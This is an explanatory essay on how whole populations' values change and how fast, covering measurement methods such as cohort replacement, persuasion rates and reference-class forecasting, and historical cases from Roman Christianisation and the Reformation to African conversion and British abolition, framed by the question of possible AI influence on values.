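# Rapid Changes in the Values of Whole Populations, and What They Suggest About AI Influence

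## What counts as a mass change of values, and how it is measured

A mass change of values is a large shift, within about one generation, in what a population considers good, right or worth pursuing, or in how it regards a particular group, policy or practice. In this way, whole societies have changed their religion, turned against a minority or come to accept one, dropped an old custom, or adopted democracy.

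These episodes are relevant to artificial intelligence because people now ask chatbots and similar systems questions they used to put to newspapers, teachers, search engines or friends. If AI systems come to supply much of what people read and answer many of their questions, could they change a population's values? Can past changes show how fast that would happen and how long it would last? The answers depend partly on what counts as a change, because what people say, do and believe can change at quite different speeds.

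### Values, attitudes and norms

A value is a lasting view of what is good, right or worth pursuing. It is broader and usually more stable than an opinion on one question. Schwartz (2022), a social psychologist, describes values as strongly felt beliefs about desirable goals, which people use as standards of judgement. Values also apply across situations. Obedience and honesty, for example, may matter to a person at work, at school, in politics and among strangers (European Social Survey, 2023).

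An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular person, group, policy or practice. Someone who has always valued equality may still change their attitude to same-sex marriage within a year, because they have come to see marriage as a question of equality. Most surveys and experiments measure attitudes, so most of the evidence on "value change" is evidence on attitudes. If many related attitudes shift together and the shift lasts, it is more likely that the underlying value has changed, but this cannot be established from a single survey question.

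A norm is a shared expectation about what others do and approve of, and it can change while private views stay the same. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, the philosopher Nickel (2025) discusses Norway in the 1970s, where people largely stopped using the formal word for "you". Norwegians who still valued formality and hierarchy had to stop using it too if they wanted to talk naturally with anyone. Nickel nevertheless expects that, in the long run, a nearly universal change of norm will come with a change of values.

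Nickel also objects to the simple picture in which most people in a society give up one set of values for another. Young people may adopt values in a setting so new that they had none to replace, as early internet users did with open access. Different groups may also move in different directions. A national average would show no change if half of the population moved ten points towards a view and the other half moved ten points away from it.

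Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for a "large" shift. To compare questions with different answer scales, they usually express changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers are spread. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) singles out changes of more than 0.8 SD between the first and last survey. On a yes-or-no question, a rise in support from 30% to 70% is about that large.

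### Private conviction and public compliance

Social or political pressure sometimes leads people to publicly express views they do not hold. This is called preference falsification, and it can make a population's values seem to have changed when people have only changed what they say. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, noted that psychologists knew very little about how outward conformity relates to real changes of attitude, although everyone has met people who conform to a group's norms without accepting them.

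Kelman distinguished three processes of social influence, which he reviewed half a century later in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). In compliance, a person goes along to gain a reward or avoid a punishment, but only while someone is watching. In identification, a person adopts a view because it belongs to a relationship or group they care about, and keeps it while that tie matters. In internalisation, a person accepts a view because it fits values they already have, and no longer needs the original source to sustain it. Kelman wanted the model to specify when induced changes are superficial and temporary and when they become part of someone's own beliefs.

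The distinction matters for reversibility, which is how far and how quickly a change is undone once the pressure that caused it ends. Historians can compare what people wrote privately with what they said publicly, and can look at how people behaved after a regime fell or a law lapsed. This evidence is ambiguous because a new government often brings pressure in the opposite direction, so a quick reversal does not prove that the earlier conviction was insincere.

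### Six mechanisms

At least six mechanisms can move the views or behaviour of a population, and large changes usually combine several of them.

- Persuasion: people hear or read a message and respond to its information, its arguments or its emotional pull.
- Schooling of the young: teachers and textbooks shape children's views before those views have settled.
- Coercion: an authority punishes people who voice or practise the wrong view.
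- Material incentives: people gain money, land, work or status by adopting a view or a practice.
- Influence through personal ties: people take over the views of relatives, friends and colleagues whom they trust.
- Coordination on a new norm: people who would be willing to change wait until enough others do, and then follow.

When people coordinate their behavior, there can be a tipping point, a share of adopters above which most others join in. A custom may then disappear within a few years, even though private opinion had turned against it long before.

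Control of the channel, where one actor decides what a population can read, hear or be taught, is a condition under which these mechanisms operate. It strengthens persuasion and schooling because rival messages no longer reach the audience. It also makes it harder for dissenters to coordinate, because they cannot find out how many others agree with them.

### Changed minds and changed populations

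Public opinion can shift even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with other views reach adulthood. This is now usually called cohort replacement. Change that comes from individuals changing their minds is called within-person change. Firebaugh's *Where does social change come from* separates the two, using surveys of Americans' attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988.

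A simple calculation gives the speed of replacement. One multiplies the share of adults replaced each year by the difference in support between those who enter the adult population and those who leave it. Suppose that 1.8% of adults are replaced each year, which is about right for a stable population in which adult life lasts 55 years. If support for some view is 30 points higher among the entrants than among the leavers, replacement yields

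0.018 × 30 = 0.54 points a year,

or about 5 points in a decade and 13 or 14 in a generation of 25 years. Even if every entrant held the view and no leaver did, the yearly shift would be only 1.8 points. So when support rises by three points a year, and migration is small, some of the people who were already adults must have changed their minds, or at least their answers.

The same arithmetic limits what a government can do through schools alone. Twelve years of school leavers make up about 22% of adults. If a new curriculum left their support 30 points above that of the people they replaced, average support among all adults would rise by about 6.5 points. Replacement also has no effect on the average where the generations agree. In the United States, views on legal abortion differ little between generations and more between survey years, according to *Does support for the legal right to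 an abortion differ across generations*.

Schooling changes values slowly, but its effects may last longer. According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, attitudes change easily in childhood and early adulthood and become harder to change afterwards. The hypothesis has exceptions. *Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders* reports that in New Zealand, older cohorts as well as younger ones became less prejudiced between 2014 and 2024.

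Most opinion polls use a new sample each time, so researchers can track groups born in the same years but not individuals. Differences in these groups' answers can reflect three kinds of effects. Age effects come from getting older, period effects come from events that touch everyone at once, and cohort effects are the lasting marks of the time in which a person grew up. A respondent's age and the survey year together determine the birth year, so no statistical method can separate all three effects without extra assumptions.

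Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey settle for an easier comparison. For each survey question they fit one model that predicts answers from birth cohort alone, and another that also lets the average of each cohort drift in a straight line over time. Their measure is

τ = (variance explained by cohort alone) / (variance explained by cohort and time together).

A τ near 1 means that birth year accounts for nearly all of the change, as it would if values changed only because younger cohorts replaced older ones, and a τ near 0 means that all cohorts changed together. τ was calculated for 56 questions from the World Values Survey, asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Most answers hardly changed over those four decades. Where they did, replacement tended to account for more of the change on sensitive questions than on less sensitive ones.

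Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, so they show directly whether individuals change. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested whether people who changed their answer between the first and second interviews kept the new answer at the third. They used 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults that interviewed some respondents three times over four years. If people have settled views and their answers only fluctuate randomly, about half of those who switched should switch back. On whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape, 257 of 2,259 respondents switched, and 147 of them kept the new answer, compared with about 129 expected from random fluctuation. The 18 extra people are less than 1% of the sample.

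The figure was below 1% for most of the 183 items and no higher than 5% for any. Views on gay rights showed more lasting change than most. So did public behaviour such as going to church or joining a political party, perhaps because it brings people new company that helps the change last.

Four years is a short time in which to detect change in adults. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used much longer panels and found lasting but small changes on most questions. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, cite an average from Lersch's work of about 0.07 SD in ten years. At that rate, a shift of 0.8 SD would take more than a century, even if everyone moved in the same direction. In their own analysis of 609 items from five countries, change within persons typically accounted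 for about 9% of the systematic variation in answers, and the rest came from differences that already existed when people entered the survey.

All five countries were rich democracies in which no single actor controlled what adults could read. The panels therefore provide a baseline for ordinary times, but they do not show the most that a determined government or a new medium could change people's values.

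### The persuasion rate

Researchers estimate how many minds a message changes by comparing people who had access to it with people who did not. Sometimes they assign access at random, but often they rely on a natural experiment, in which chance or something close to it, such as a transmitter's reach, determined who had access. The raw difference between the groups can mislead, because some people with access never heard the message and others already agreed with it.

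The persuasion rate corrects for both. It is the share of those who received a message, and were not already convinced, whom the message won over. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use it to compare studies of advertising, election campaigns, fundraising and news:

f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × 1 / (1 − y0)

T is the group with more access to the message and C is the comparison group. The shares of each group that adopt the behaviour or view are yT and yC, and the shares that actually receive the message are eT and eC. The share that would have adopted the behaviour or view without the message is y0.

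In an invented example, a radio station campaigns for a reform and reaches 70% of people in one region and 20% in another. Support for the reform is 52% in the first region and 49% in the second, and would have been 48% in both without the station. Support differs by 3 points and exposure by 50, so hearing the station raises support by 0.03 / 0.50 = 0.06, or six points. Without the station, 52% of people would not have supported the reform, so f = 0.06 / 0.52, or about 11.5%.

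Researchers seldom observe y0. If exposure is random and the persuasion rate is the same for everyone, they can calculate it as yC − eC × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC), which in this example is 0.49 − 0.20 × 0.06, or about 48%. Many studies use yC instead, which is accurate enough when few people in the comparison group heard the message or when the message had little effect.

The correction can be large. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give an example in which letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the target group received a letter, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. They find persuasion rates of roughly 10 to 20% in several studies of partisan news coverage, although the raw effects on vote shares range from 0.4 to 11.2 percentage points. By contrast, reviews of large numbers of advertising experiments found that many advertisements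 had no detectable effect on sales.

A persuasion rate also has to be converted into a change in total support before it can describe a shift in a whole population. If everyone in the invented country heard the station, support would rise from 48% to 54%. That could decide a referendum, but most people would not have changed their minds. Ten rounds at the same rate would bring support to about 85%, but only if the people who had resisted nine times were as open to the tenth message as the first listeners were to the first. Studies of advertising suggest they would not be, because repeating an advertisement many times brings diminishing returns.

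The measure has technical weaknesses too. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, by the economists Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee, shows that the usual formula often overstates the true causal rate. One problem is that the exposure term covers people whose access differed between the groups, while 1 − y0 covers the whole population, and these two sets of people may not be equally easy to convince. The rate also doesn't measure how long an effect lasts. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define persuasion as influence through messages, which excludes payment and force, even though these caused much of the change in some of the largest historical cases.

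### Forecasting from past cases

Using history to judge what AI might do is a form of forecasting from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to base a forecast on. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that forecasters concentrate on the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. They recommended an "external approach", which starts from those outcomes.

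Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story of Kahneman's that shows the difference. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When then asked about comparable teams, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and finished in eight years. Flyvbjerg, who applied the method to the costs of railways and roads, divides it into three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it.

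Particular knowledge of the new case still counts, but Kahneman and Tversky would shrink it towards the average of the class:

corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's forecast − class average)

where ρ is the correlation between forecasts of this kind and actual outcomes. Suppose that past campaigns moved opinion by 3 points on average, that an expert expects 15 points from a new one, and that ρ is 0.25. The corrected forecast is 3 + 0.25 × 12, or 6 points.

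Choosing a reference class is harder than calculating from it. Narrowing the class makes its cases more alike but may leave too few to show the range of outcomes. An AI system resembles a broadcaster in its reach, a teacher in its patience with one pupil, and a friend in its manner, and each resemblance suggests a different set of precedents. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is difficult to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky accept the second limitation because a fallible forecaster who tries to predict rare, exceptional outcomes will raise many false alarms.

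The main danger in studying mass changes of values is that people remember the campaigns that succeeded. Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts too may mostly recall surprising or memorable cases. Most people know that Christianity spread through the Roman Empire, but few can name the competing cults that died out. Suppose that 10 of 100 campaigns to change a population's values succeed, and historians write about all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures. A reader of their books would put the success rate at 50%, five times the true figure.

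The remedy is to pick cases without regard to how they ended. Advertising experiments come close to this, because the advertiser commits to the test before knowing the result. A fixed list of survey questions also comes close, and large shifts were rare on the one Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey used. People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a change, because once it is complete it may no longer look like one. Kiley and Vaisey note that more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

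## Religious conversion: Rome, the Reformation and twentieth-century Africa

A religion gives its followers rules about marriage, charity, diet and burial as well as beliefs about God, so conversion can change much of what a person considers right. The Christianisation of Rome, the Protestant Reformation and the spread of Christianity in Africa are famous successes, so they can show how a population converts but not how often attempts at conversion fail. Several rulers tried to undo conversions, and their efforts give some idea of how deep the changes went.

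### Growth through friends and kin in the Roman Empire

Scholars once assumed that Christianity spread through mass conversions. The Book of Acts describes some, and as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Rodney Stark's *The Rise of Christianity* explains, it was hard to see how else a thousand people could become forty million in under 400 years. Stark, an American sociologist, argued in that book in 1996 that steady growth would have been enough. He assumed, as Psephizo's *What will revival look like?* recounts, that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40, that the empire had 60 million inhabitants, and that the number of Christians grew by 40% a decade. In year t there would then be

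N(t) = 1,000 × 1.4^((t − 40)/10)

Christians. By 350, after 31 decades, the formula gives about 34 million.

| Year | Christians | Share of the empire | Average gain since the previous row, in points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% | – |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2.0% | 0.3 |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% | 1.7 |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56.5% | 9.2 |

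At a constant rate of growth, Christians would remain a tiny share of the Roman population for two centuries and then become a majority in little more than another hundred years. Constant growth can therefore explain the late surge without a miracle or a sudden change of mood.

The mechanism is influence through personal ties. Turchin, a scientist who models historical change, describes this as people converting people. The more Christians there are, the more likely an unbeliever is to meet one. Stark drew the idea from modern religious movements. In the 1960s he and the sociologist John Lofland followed some of the first American converts to the Unification Church, and found that people joined once their ties to members outweighed their ties to outsiders. Stark also cited Mormon records in which about one in a thousand of missionaries' cold calls led to a conversion, compared with about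 half of first meetings held in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. That contrast exaggerates the effect of friendship, since people who agree to such a meeting are probably interested already. Stark added that Christians nursed the sick during epidemics, so more Christians survived.

A plausible growth rate does little to confirm the account of conversion behind it, because very different starting numbers give similar rates. Stark's 40% a decade is the rate needed to get from about 1,000 Christians in AD 40 to about 6 million in 300, and nobody counted Christians at either date. Ehrman, in *Playing with the numbers of Christians*, starts with about 20 followers soon after Jesus's death and assumes 6 million in 312, which requires 56% a decade. Doubling the starting number to 40 lowers the rate only to about 53%.

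Growth is also unlikely to have been constant. Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity, supposes a very rapid start and then a sharp slowdown. Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million* quotes him pointing out that growth of 300% a decade would have produced over a billion Christians by the year 160. Even at Stark's rate of 40% a decade, Christians would outnumber the empire's whole population by about the year 367. A simple correction is to let the ratio of Christians to non-Christians grow by 40% a decade, instead of the number of Christians, so that growth slows as fewer people remain to convert. This barely changes the figure for 300 but reduces the one for 350 from 34 million to about 22 million.

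Stark had two outside checks on his growth rate. One was the Mormon church, which had grown by an average of 43% a decade, according to a summary in the FRDB Archives, a collection of old forum discussions. This shows that such growth is possible, but the Mormons are an unusually successful movement, and many of their new members were born into it. The other check was the historian Roger Bagnall's estimate that about 18% of Egyptians were Christian around 313, close to the 16% that Stark's formula gives for the whole empire. Bagnall based his estimate on how many people in surviving papyri had recognisably Christian names. This is better evidence because Stark did not use it to set his rate. But Egypt was one province, and Christians were much more numerous in some regions than in others. Parents' choice of names is also an indirect sign of belief.

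### Imperial favour and Julian's reversal

The emperor Constantine took up Christianity in 312, and the following year he and his co-emperor Licinius made it legal throughout the empire. He gave churches money and land and freed the clergy from costly civic duties. In 380 Theodosius I told his subjects to follow the form of Christianity that the bishops of Rome and Alexandria professed, and in 391 and 392 he banned sacrifice and temple worship. After 312, people therefore had material incentives to convert as well as personal ties to Christians, and coercion became more important towards the end of the century.

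By Ehrman's figures, Christians went from almost none to 10% of the empire in the 280 years before Constantine's conversion, a gain of about 0.35 percentage points a decade. If there were 30 million Christians around the year 400, their share rose another 40 points in the next 88 years, or about 4.5 points a decade. But the number of Christians grew more slowly in the second period, by about 20% a decade compared with 56% in the first, and the shrinking supply of pagans does not fully explain the slowdown. These rough totals are therefore no evidence that imperial favour made each Christian more effective at winning converts. Imperial favour may still have mattered a great deal, since growth could have stalled at 10 or 20% under a hostile state.

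Julian, who became sole emperor in 361, tried to reverse the spread of Christianity. He had grown up as a Christian but secretly turned to the old gods. He reopened temples, restored sacrifices and withdrew the clergy's privileges. In 362 he barred Christians from teaching classical literature, which ambitious families wanted their sons to learn. He also tried to build a pagan priesthood that would care for the poor. He complained to one of his high priests that the "Galileans" fed the pagan poor as well as their own.

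Some people followed Julian into paganism. Hecebolius, a teacher of rhetoric in Constantinople, had been a fervent Christian under the previous emperor but was a pagan under Julian. According to a fifth-century church historian, he lay down at a church door after Julian's death and begged the faithful to trample on him. Kelman would call this compliance, and there were surely others like Hecebolius. But there was no mass return to the temples. When Julian went to a famous shrine near Antioch for the yearly festival of Apollo, he found only one priest, who had brought a goose from home to sacrifice.

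Julian died on campaign in Persia in June 363, after about twenty months in power, and his successor Jovian restored Christianity's position. Julian's reign shows that, two generations after Constantine, withdrawing imperial favour from Christianity was not enough to reverse its rise quickly. We can infer less about what twenty years of the same policy would have done, especially through the schools. Some people remained pagan into the sixth century, when Justinian was still ordering pagans to accept baptism or lose their property.

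### Iceland: conversion by law

Iceland adopted Christianity by law around the year 1000, before most Icelanders had converted. The island had no king. Chieftains and their followers met each summer at the Althing, an assembly that made law and settled disputes. Olaf Tryggvason, the Christian king of Norway, had sent missionaries and was holding the sons of prominent Icelanders hostage. At the Althing, Christians and pagans each declared that they would no longer live under the other side's law, and the island risked civil war.

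The main account comes from Ari Thorgilsson, an Icelandic priest who wrote more than a century later. He says the two sides left the decision to the lawspeaker Thorgeir, who was a pagan. Thorgeir lay under his cloak for a day and a night, then announced that the country must have one law, because dividing the law would destroy the peace. Everyone had to be baptized. Abandoning unwanted newborns, eating horsemeat and sacrificing to the old gods in private remained legal, but anyone who sacrificed in front of witnesses risked outlawry. A few years later the Icelanders abolished these exceptions.

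Measured by law, nearly the whole population converted in one summer, so a speed in points per decade would mean little. Under foreign pressure, people coordinated on a common religion, which many pagans could accept without thinking it true because the alternative was a feud that nobody would win. The rule on sacrifice openly separated outward conformity from inward belief, and let people keep their old beliefs as long as they did not challenge the new public norm.

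No record shows what Icelanders privately believed in 1001. Pagan burials, with horses and grave goods, seem to have ended soon after the conversion, so public practice changed fast. The institutions that could teach the new faith came later. Iceland got its first native bishop in 1056 and a church tithe in the 1090s, by which time most adults had been born after the decision at the Althing. The law changed the norm at once, and families and priests then had two or three generations to change people's values. No later ruler tried to restore paganism, so we cannot tell when the new religion could have survived without the law.

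### Printing and the Reformation

In October 1517 Martin Luther, a professor of theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated 95 theses against the Church's sale of indulgences, which were meant to reduce punishment for sins. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) reports that 32.6% of German-speaking cities had become Protestant by 1530, an average of 25 percentage points a decade. The data count cities rather than believers, and a city could adopt the Reformation while many of its inhabitants disagreed.

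Earlier reformers had failed. The Church burned the Prague preacher Jan Hus in 1415, and his movement did not spread far beyond Bohemia. Luther had the printing press, which Johannes Gutenberg had developed around 1450. Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Even in cities, only about 30% of people could read, but preachers and bystanders read the short pamphlets aloud, and woodcuts mocking the pope reached people who could not follow the text.

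Rubin tested whether printing made a difference by comparing European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. The raw comparison is misleading because presses went to large towns, university towns and the seats of bishops, where the Church was often strong. Rubin allowed for these and other differences, including distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, the two main centres of reform, and found that cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11.0 points more likely in 1600. There was no clear difference in 1530, when one would expect the effect to be largest.

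Rubin suspected that something unmeasured, such as high literacy among churchmen, had both attracted printers and slowed the Reformation. He therefore used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. Early printers came out of Gutenberg's workshop there and kept the technique secret, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press. If distance from Mainz had no other effect on religion, the differences in printing that it explains are as good as random. He estimated that a press raised the probability that a city was Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. Rubin's later published article (2014) puts the effect at 29 percentage points or more.

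These larger figures depend heavily on the instrument, distance from Mainz, and Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, gives strong reasons to doubt it. By 1480 more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries had presses, so distance from Mainz can hardly have determined which cities had one in 1500. Distances also produce false results easily. Zhao repeated an earlier analysis in which distance from Wittenberg predicted which cities became Protestant, replacing Wittenberg with each of 25 other places. Distance from 24 of them also predicted Protestantism, including distance from Rome, the seat of the papacy, and Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs. In simulations where an outcome depended on distance from one random point, distance from an unrelated point appeared statistically significant 94% of the time. The smaller estimate of about 10 points is therefore safer, although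 it could still reflect differences between the cities that Rubin did not measure.

Access to Luther's ideas also varied less than the theory requires. In Zhao's sample of pamphlets, almost half of Luther's editions came from presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg. Titles that appeared both inside and outside that radius appeared outside it only about a month later on average. People in most of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of territories that covered Germany and its neighbours, could therefore read or hear Luther's ideas within a few years, but much of the Empire remained Catholic.

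The number of printers may have mattered more than the presence of a press. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) classified the religious leaning of publications from a set of more than 108,000 books and pamphlets, based on their writers' choice of words. One more printing firm in a city just before 1517 was associated with about 20% more Protestant content afterwards. To rule out the possibility that open-minded cities attracted more printers, they used the deaths of master printers, which opened the market to newcomers at more or less random times. The result held, both in this paper and in their later one, *New media and competition* (2019).

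A city's only printer usually depended on official orders and had reason not to offend the council, which gave the authorities some control over what was printed even without formal censorship. Where several firms competed, one held the official work and the others needed something else to sell. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Dittmar and Seabold add that book prices fell by 25% when another firm entered a city's market. In cities under feudal lords, competition strongly predicted whether the city later passed Protestant church laws. The link was weaker in self-governing cities.

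Personal ties mattered here too, as in Stark's account of Rome. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016) describes a study of 457 cities in which the sociologists Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff counted the students each city sent to different universities. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of students per 1,000 residents at the reforming universities of Wittenberg or Basel nearly tripled the odds that the city later adopted the Reformation. Links to the Catholic universities of Cologne and Louvain lowered the odds by 41%. Families inclined to reform may have chosen Wittenberg for that reason, but students also came home with new convictions and with standing among people who knew them.

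### Princes, armies and forced returns

Preachers and pamphlets could win over citizens, but someone with legal authority had to abolish the Mass, take over church property and appoint new clergy. In the free imperial cities, which answered only to the emperor, councils often did this under pressure from guildsmen and merchants. Of the 65 cities, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Elsewhere the prince decided. Becker and colleagues note that some princes rejected or imposed Protestantism against their subjects' wishes.

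Princes were also influenced by one another's decisions. The emperor might punish a prince who converted, but *Adopting a new religion* (2011), by the economist Davide Cantoni, finds that the risk was smaller for a lord whose strong neighbour had already converted. Becker and colleagues, citing Cantoni's work, report that a rise of one standard deviation in the share of neighbouring princes who had converted made a prince 17 percentage points more likely to convert. This resembles the tipping points found in the decline of some customs, except that each prince's decision bound thousands of subjects.

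Emperor Charles V invaded Protestant territories in 1546 to restore Catholicism. He defeated the Protestant princes, but a rebellion that included former allies overturned his settlement and drove him into Italy by 1552. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory, and subjects who disagreed could emigrate. Charles failed mainly because he lacked the power to hold what he had conquered, so his defeat is weak evidence about the convictions of ordinary Protestants.

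The Habsburgs later succeeded in restoring Catholicism in their own lands. Many Austrian cities were Protestant by 1560. Rudolf II began to suppress Protestant worship in 1578, but Zhao cites evidence that the number of Protestants fell dramatically only after 1620. By then the Habsburgs had crushed a revolt in Bohemia, and over the following years they expelled Protestant clergy and made people choose between conversion and exile. Most of those who stayed eventually became Catholic, and so did their descendants. But when Joseph II granted toleration in 1781, tens of thousands of people in Austria and the Czech lands, whose families had pretended to be Catholic for about 150 years, declared themselves Protestants. Soviet campaigns against religion, which lasted a much shorter time, also failed to eliminate belief.

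Force could reverse a religious change among most of a population, but doing so took decades and relied on removing the people who resisted. Where Protestantism survived, people's beliefs also changed slowly. The historian Gerald Strauss found that Lutheran inspectors in the later sixteenth century kept meeting villagers who could barely recite the catechism. But some effects lasted for centuries. Luther wanted every Christian to read the Bible, and in Prussia in 1871, literacy was still 8 percentage points higher in wholly Protestant counties than in wholly Catholic ones, according to work that Becker and colleagues review.

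### Africa since 1900

In sub-Saharan Africa, the Christian share of the population rose from about 9% in 1900 to 57% in 2010, according to the Pew Research Center's *Tolerance and Tension* (2010), which drew on the World Religion Database. That is an average of 4.4 points a decade, close to the pace in the Roman Empire after Constantine. Islam grew too, from 14% to 29%, while the share who mainly followed traditional African religions fell from 76% to 13%. The number of Christians increased almost seventyfold, from 7 million to 470 million, but the population grew more than tenfold, so conversion explains only a sixfold rise.

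The early figures are reconstructions, based partly on the records of churches that had reasons to report high numbers. A 2008 comparison by the sociologist Becky Hsu and colleagues found that the closely related World Christian Database agreed well with other sources overall but gave consistently higher shares of Christians. The change in Africa is so large that an error of a few percentage points would not alter the overall pattern.

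Schools were one of the main ways Christianity spread. Missions ran most of the schools in much of colonial Africa, especially in British colonies, and literacy in a European language led to paid work as a clerk, teacher or interpreter. This gave even parents who cared little about doctrine a reason to send their children, who then spent years under Christian teachers. The rise of 4.4 points a decade could have come entirely from cohort replacement. If 1.8% of adults are replaced each year, the Christian share needs to be only about 24 points higher among people entering adulthood than among those who die. The speed of the change is therefore not evidence that many older Africans abandoned their religion, though some did.

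Several studies have looked for lasting effects of missions by comparing places or ethnic groups that had more and less contact with missionaries. The economist Nathan Nunn found in 2010 that descendants of the ethnic groups with the most contact are more likely to call themselves Christian today. Most of the other research concerns schooling. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that colonial regions where Protestant missionaries dominated have higher literacy than those where Catholics did. They also cite a later study by Nunn, which found that both Protestant and Catholic missions raised education in the long run, with women gaining more in Protestant areas.

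The data on where the missions were is weak. Many researchers took the locations from atlases that missionary societies published for their supporters. Remi Jedwab, Felix Meier zu Selhausen and Alexander Moradi compared such atlases with yearly church records from Ghana, and found that the atlases left out many missions and were more likely to show large, early and prominent ones. Missionaries also settled first in healthier, richer and more accessible places, which might have had more schools and converts even without the missions. The studies support a link between mission schooling and later religion, but its size is uncertain.

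Missionaries were also too few to have converted a continent alone. African teachers and evangelists did much of the converting, and Africans founded thousands of churches outside missionary control. The anthropologist Robin Horton argued in 1971 that many people would have moved towards a single high god anyway. In his view, local spirits explained village life while a supreme being governed the wider world, and trade, migration and colonial rule were drawing people into that wider world. He thought Christianity and Islam gave a ready-made form to a change already under way. The theory helps to explain why both religions grew at the same time, but it is hard to test because missionaries or Muslim traders reached almost every region in the same decades as these wider contacts.

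Most African countries became independent around 1960, which removed one source of pressure, and many governments then took over the mission schools. Christianity kept growing. The Center for the Study of Global Christianity estimated that Christians made up about 39% of the whole continent's population, including the mostly Muslim north, in 1970 and projected about 49% for 2020, a gain of about 2 points a decade. By then African parents, pastors and teachers were passing on the religion themselves.

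New beliefs often joined the old ones instead of replacing them. For its report, Pew surveyed more than 25,000 people in 19 countries, most of whom said that religion was very important to them. In 11 of the countries, about a quarter or more also believed that charms, shrines or other sacred objects could protect them from harm. In South Africa, a mostly Christian country, more than half believed the same of sacrifices to ancestors or spirits.

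## Campaigns against slavery and footbinding

In the late eighteenth century, Britain was one of the world's largest slave-trading nations. A century later, mothers across much of China still bound their daughters' feet. Private associations campaigned against both practices, and within about two generations both had largely ended. Historians dispute how much the campaigners contributed, because economic changes may have been enough to end either practice.

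### Petitions against the slave trade

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors and merchants in the ports, and William Wilberforce argued for abolition in Parliament. Parliament received about 100 petitions with at least 60,000 signatures in 1788, and 519 petitions with about 390,000 in 1792. Nearly all the signatories were men, so about one adult man in seven had signed. Many families also gave up sugar grown by slaves.

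In April 1792 the House of Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed, and the campaign then collapsed. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had revolted in 1791, and Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793. Defenders of the trade could now present abolition as a French idea, and new laws in 1795 restricted public meetings. The London committee did not meet between 1797 and 1804. The campaign's supporters probably still opposed the trade, but public agitation had become dangerous.

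The campaign revived after 1804. In 1806 its leaders won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented as a way to weaken Britain's enemies. In 1807 the Commons voted by 283 to 16 to abolish the British slave trade altogether.

Slavery itself remained legal in the colonies for another generation. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 convinced many people in Britain that slavery could not last, and in 1833 more than a million people signed petitions against it. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that year. The government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, and most of the freed people had to go on working for their former owners until 1838.

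### Ideas or economic interest

The historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when it was no longer profitable. In his account, the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and British manufacturers who wanted free trade turned against the planters' protected market. He thought the campaigners succeeded because powerful economic groups had come to agree with them, though he did not think the campaigners were insincere.

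Seymour Drescher attacked the first step of this argument in *Econocide* (1977). He showed that the West Indies' share of British trade was no smaller in the years around 1807 than before the American war, and that planters were opening new land. On these figures, Parliament damaged a valuable part of the economy. Drescher also pointed to Manchester, where more than 10,000 people signed a petition at the start of the campaign although the town's mills used cotton grown by slaves. Other historians have since defended part of Williams's case. David Ryden argued that a glut of sugar had lowered prices just before 1807, which made it easier for Parliament to act against the planters.

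Economic interest may therefore help explain when Parliament acted, but it does not explain why hundreds of thousands of people with nothing to gain signed petitions. The petitions show how many people were willing to take a public position, but not what most Britons thought, because signing took little effort and nobody surveyed the people who did not sign.

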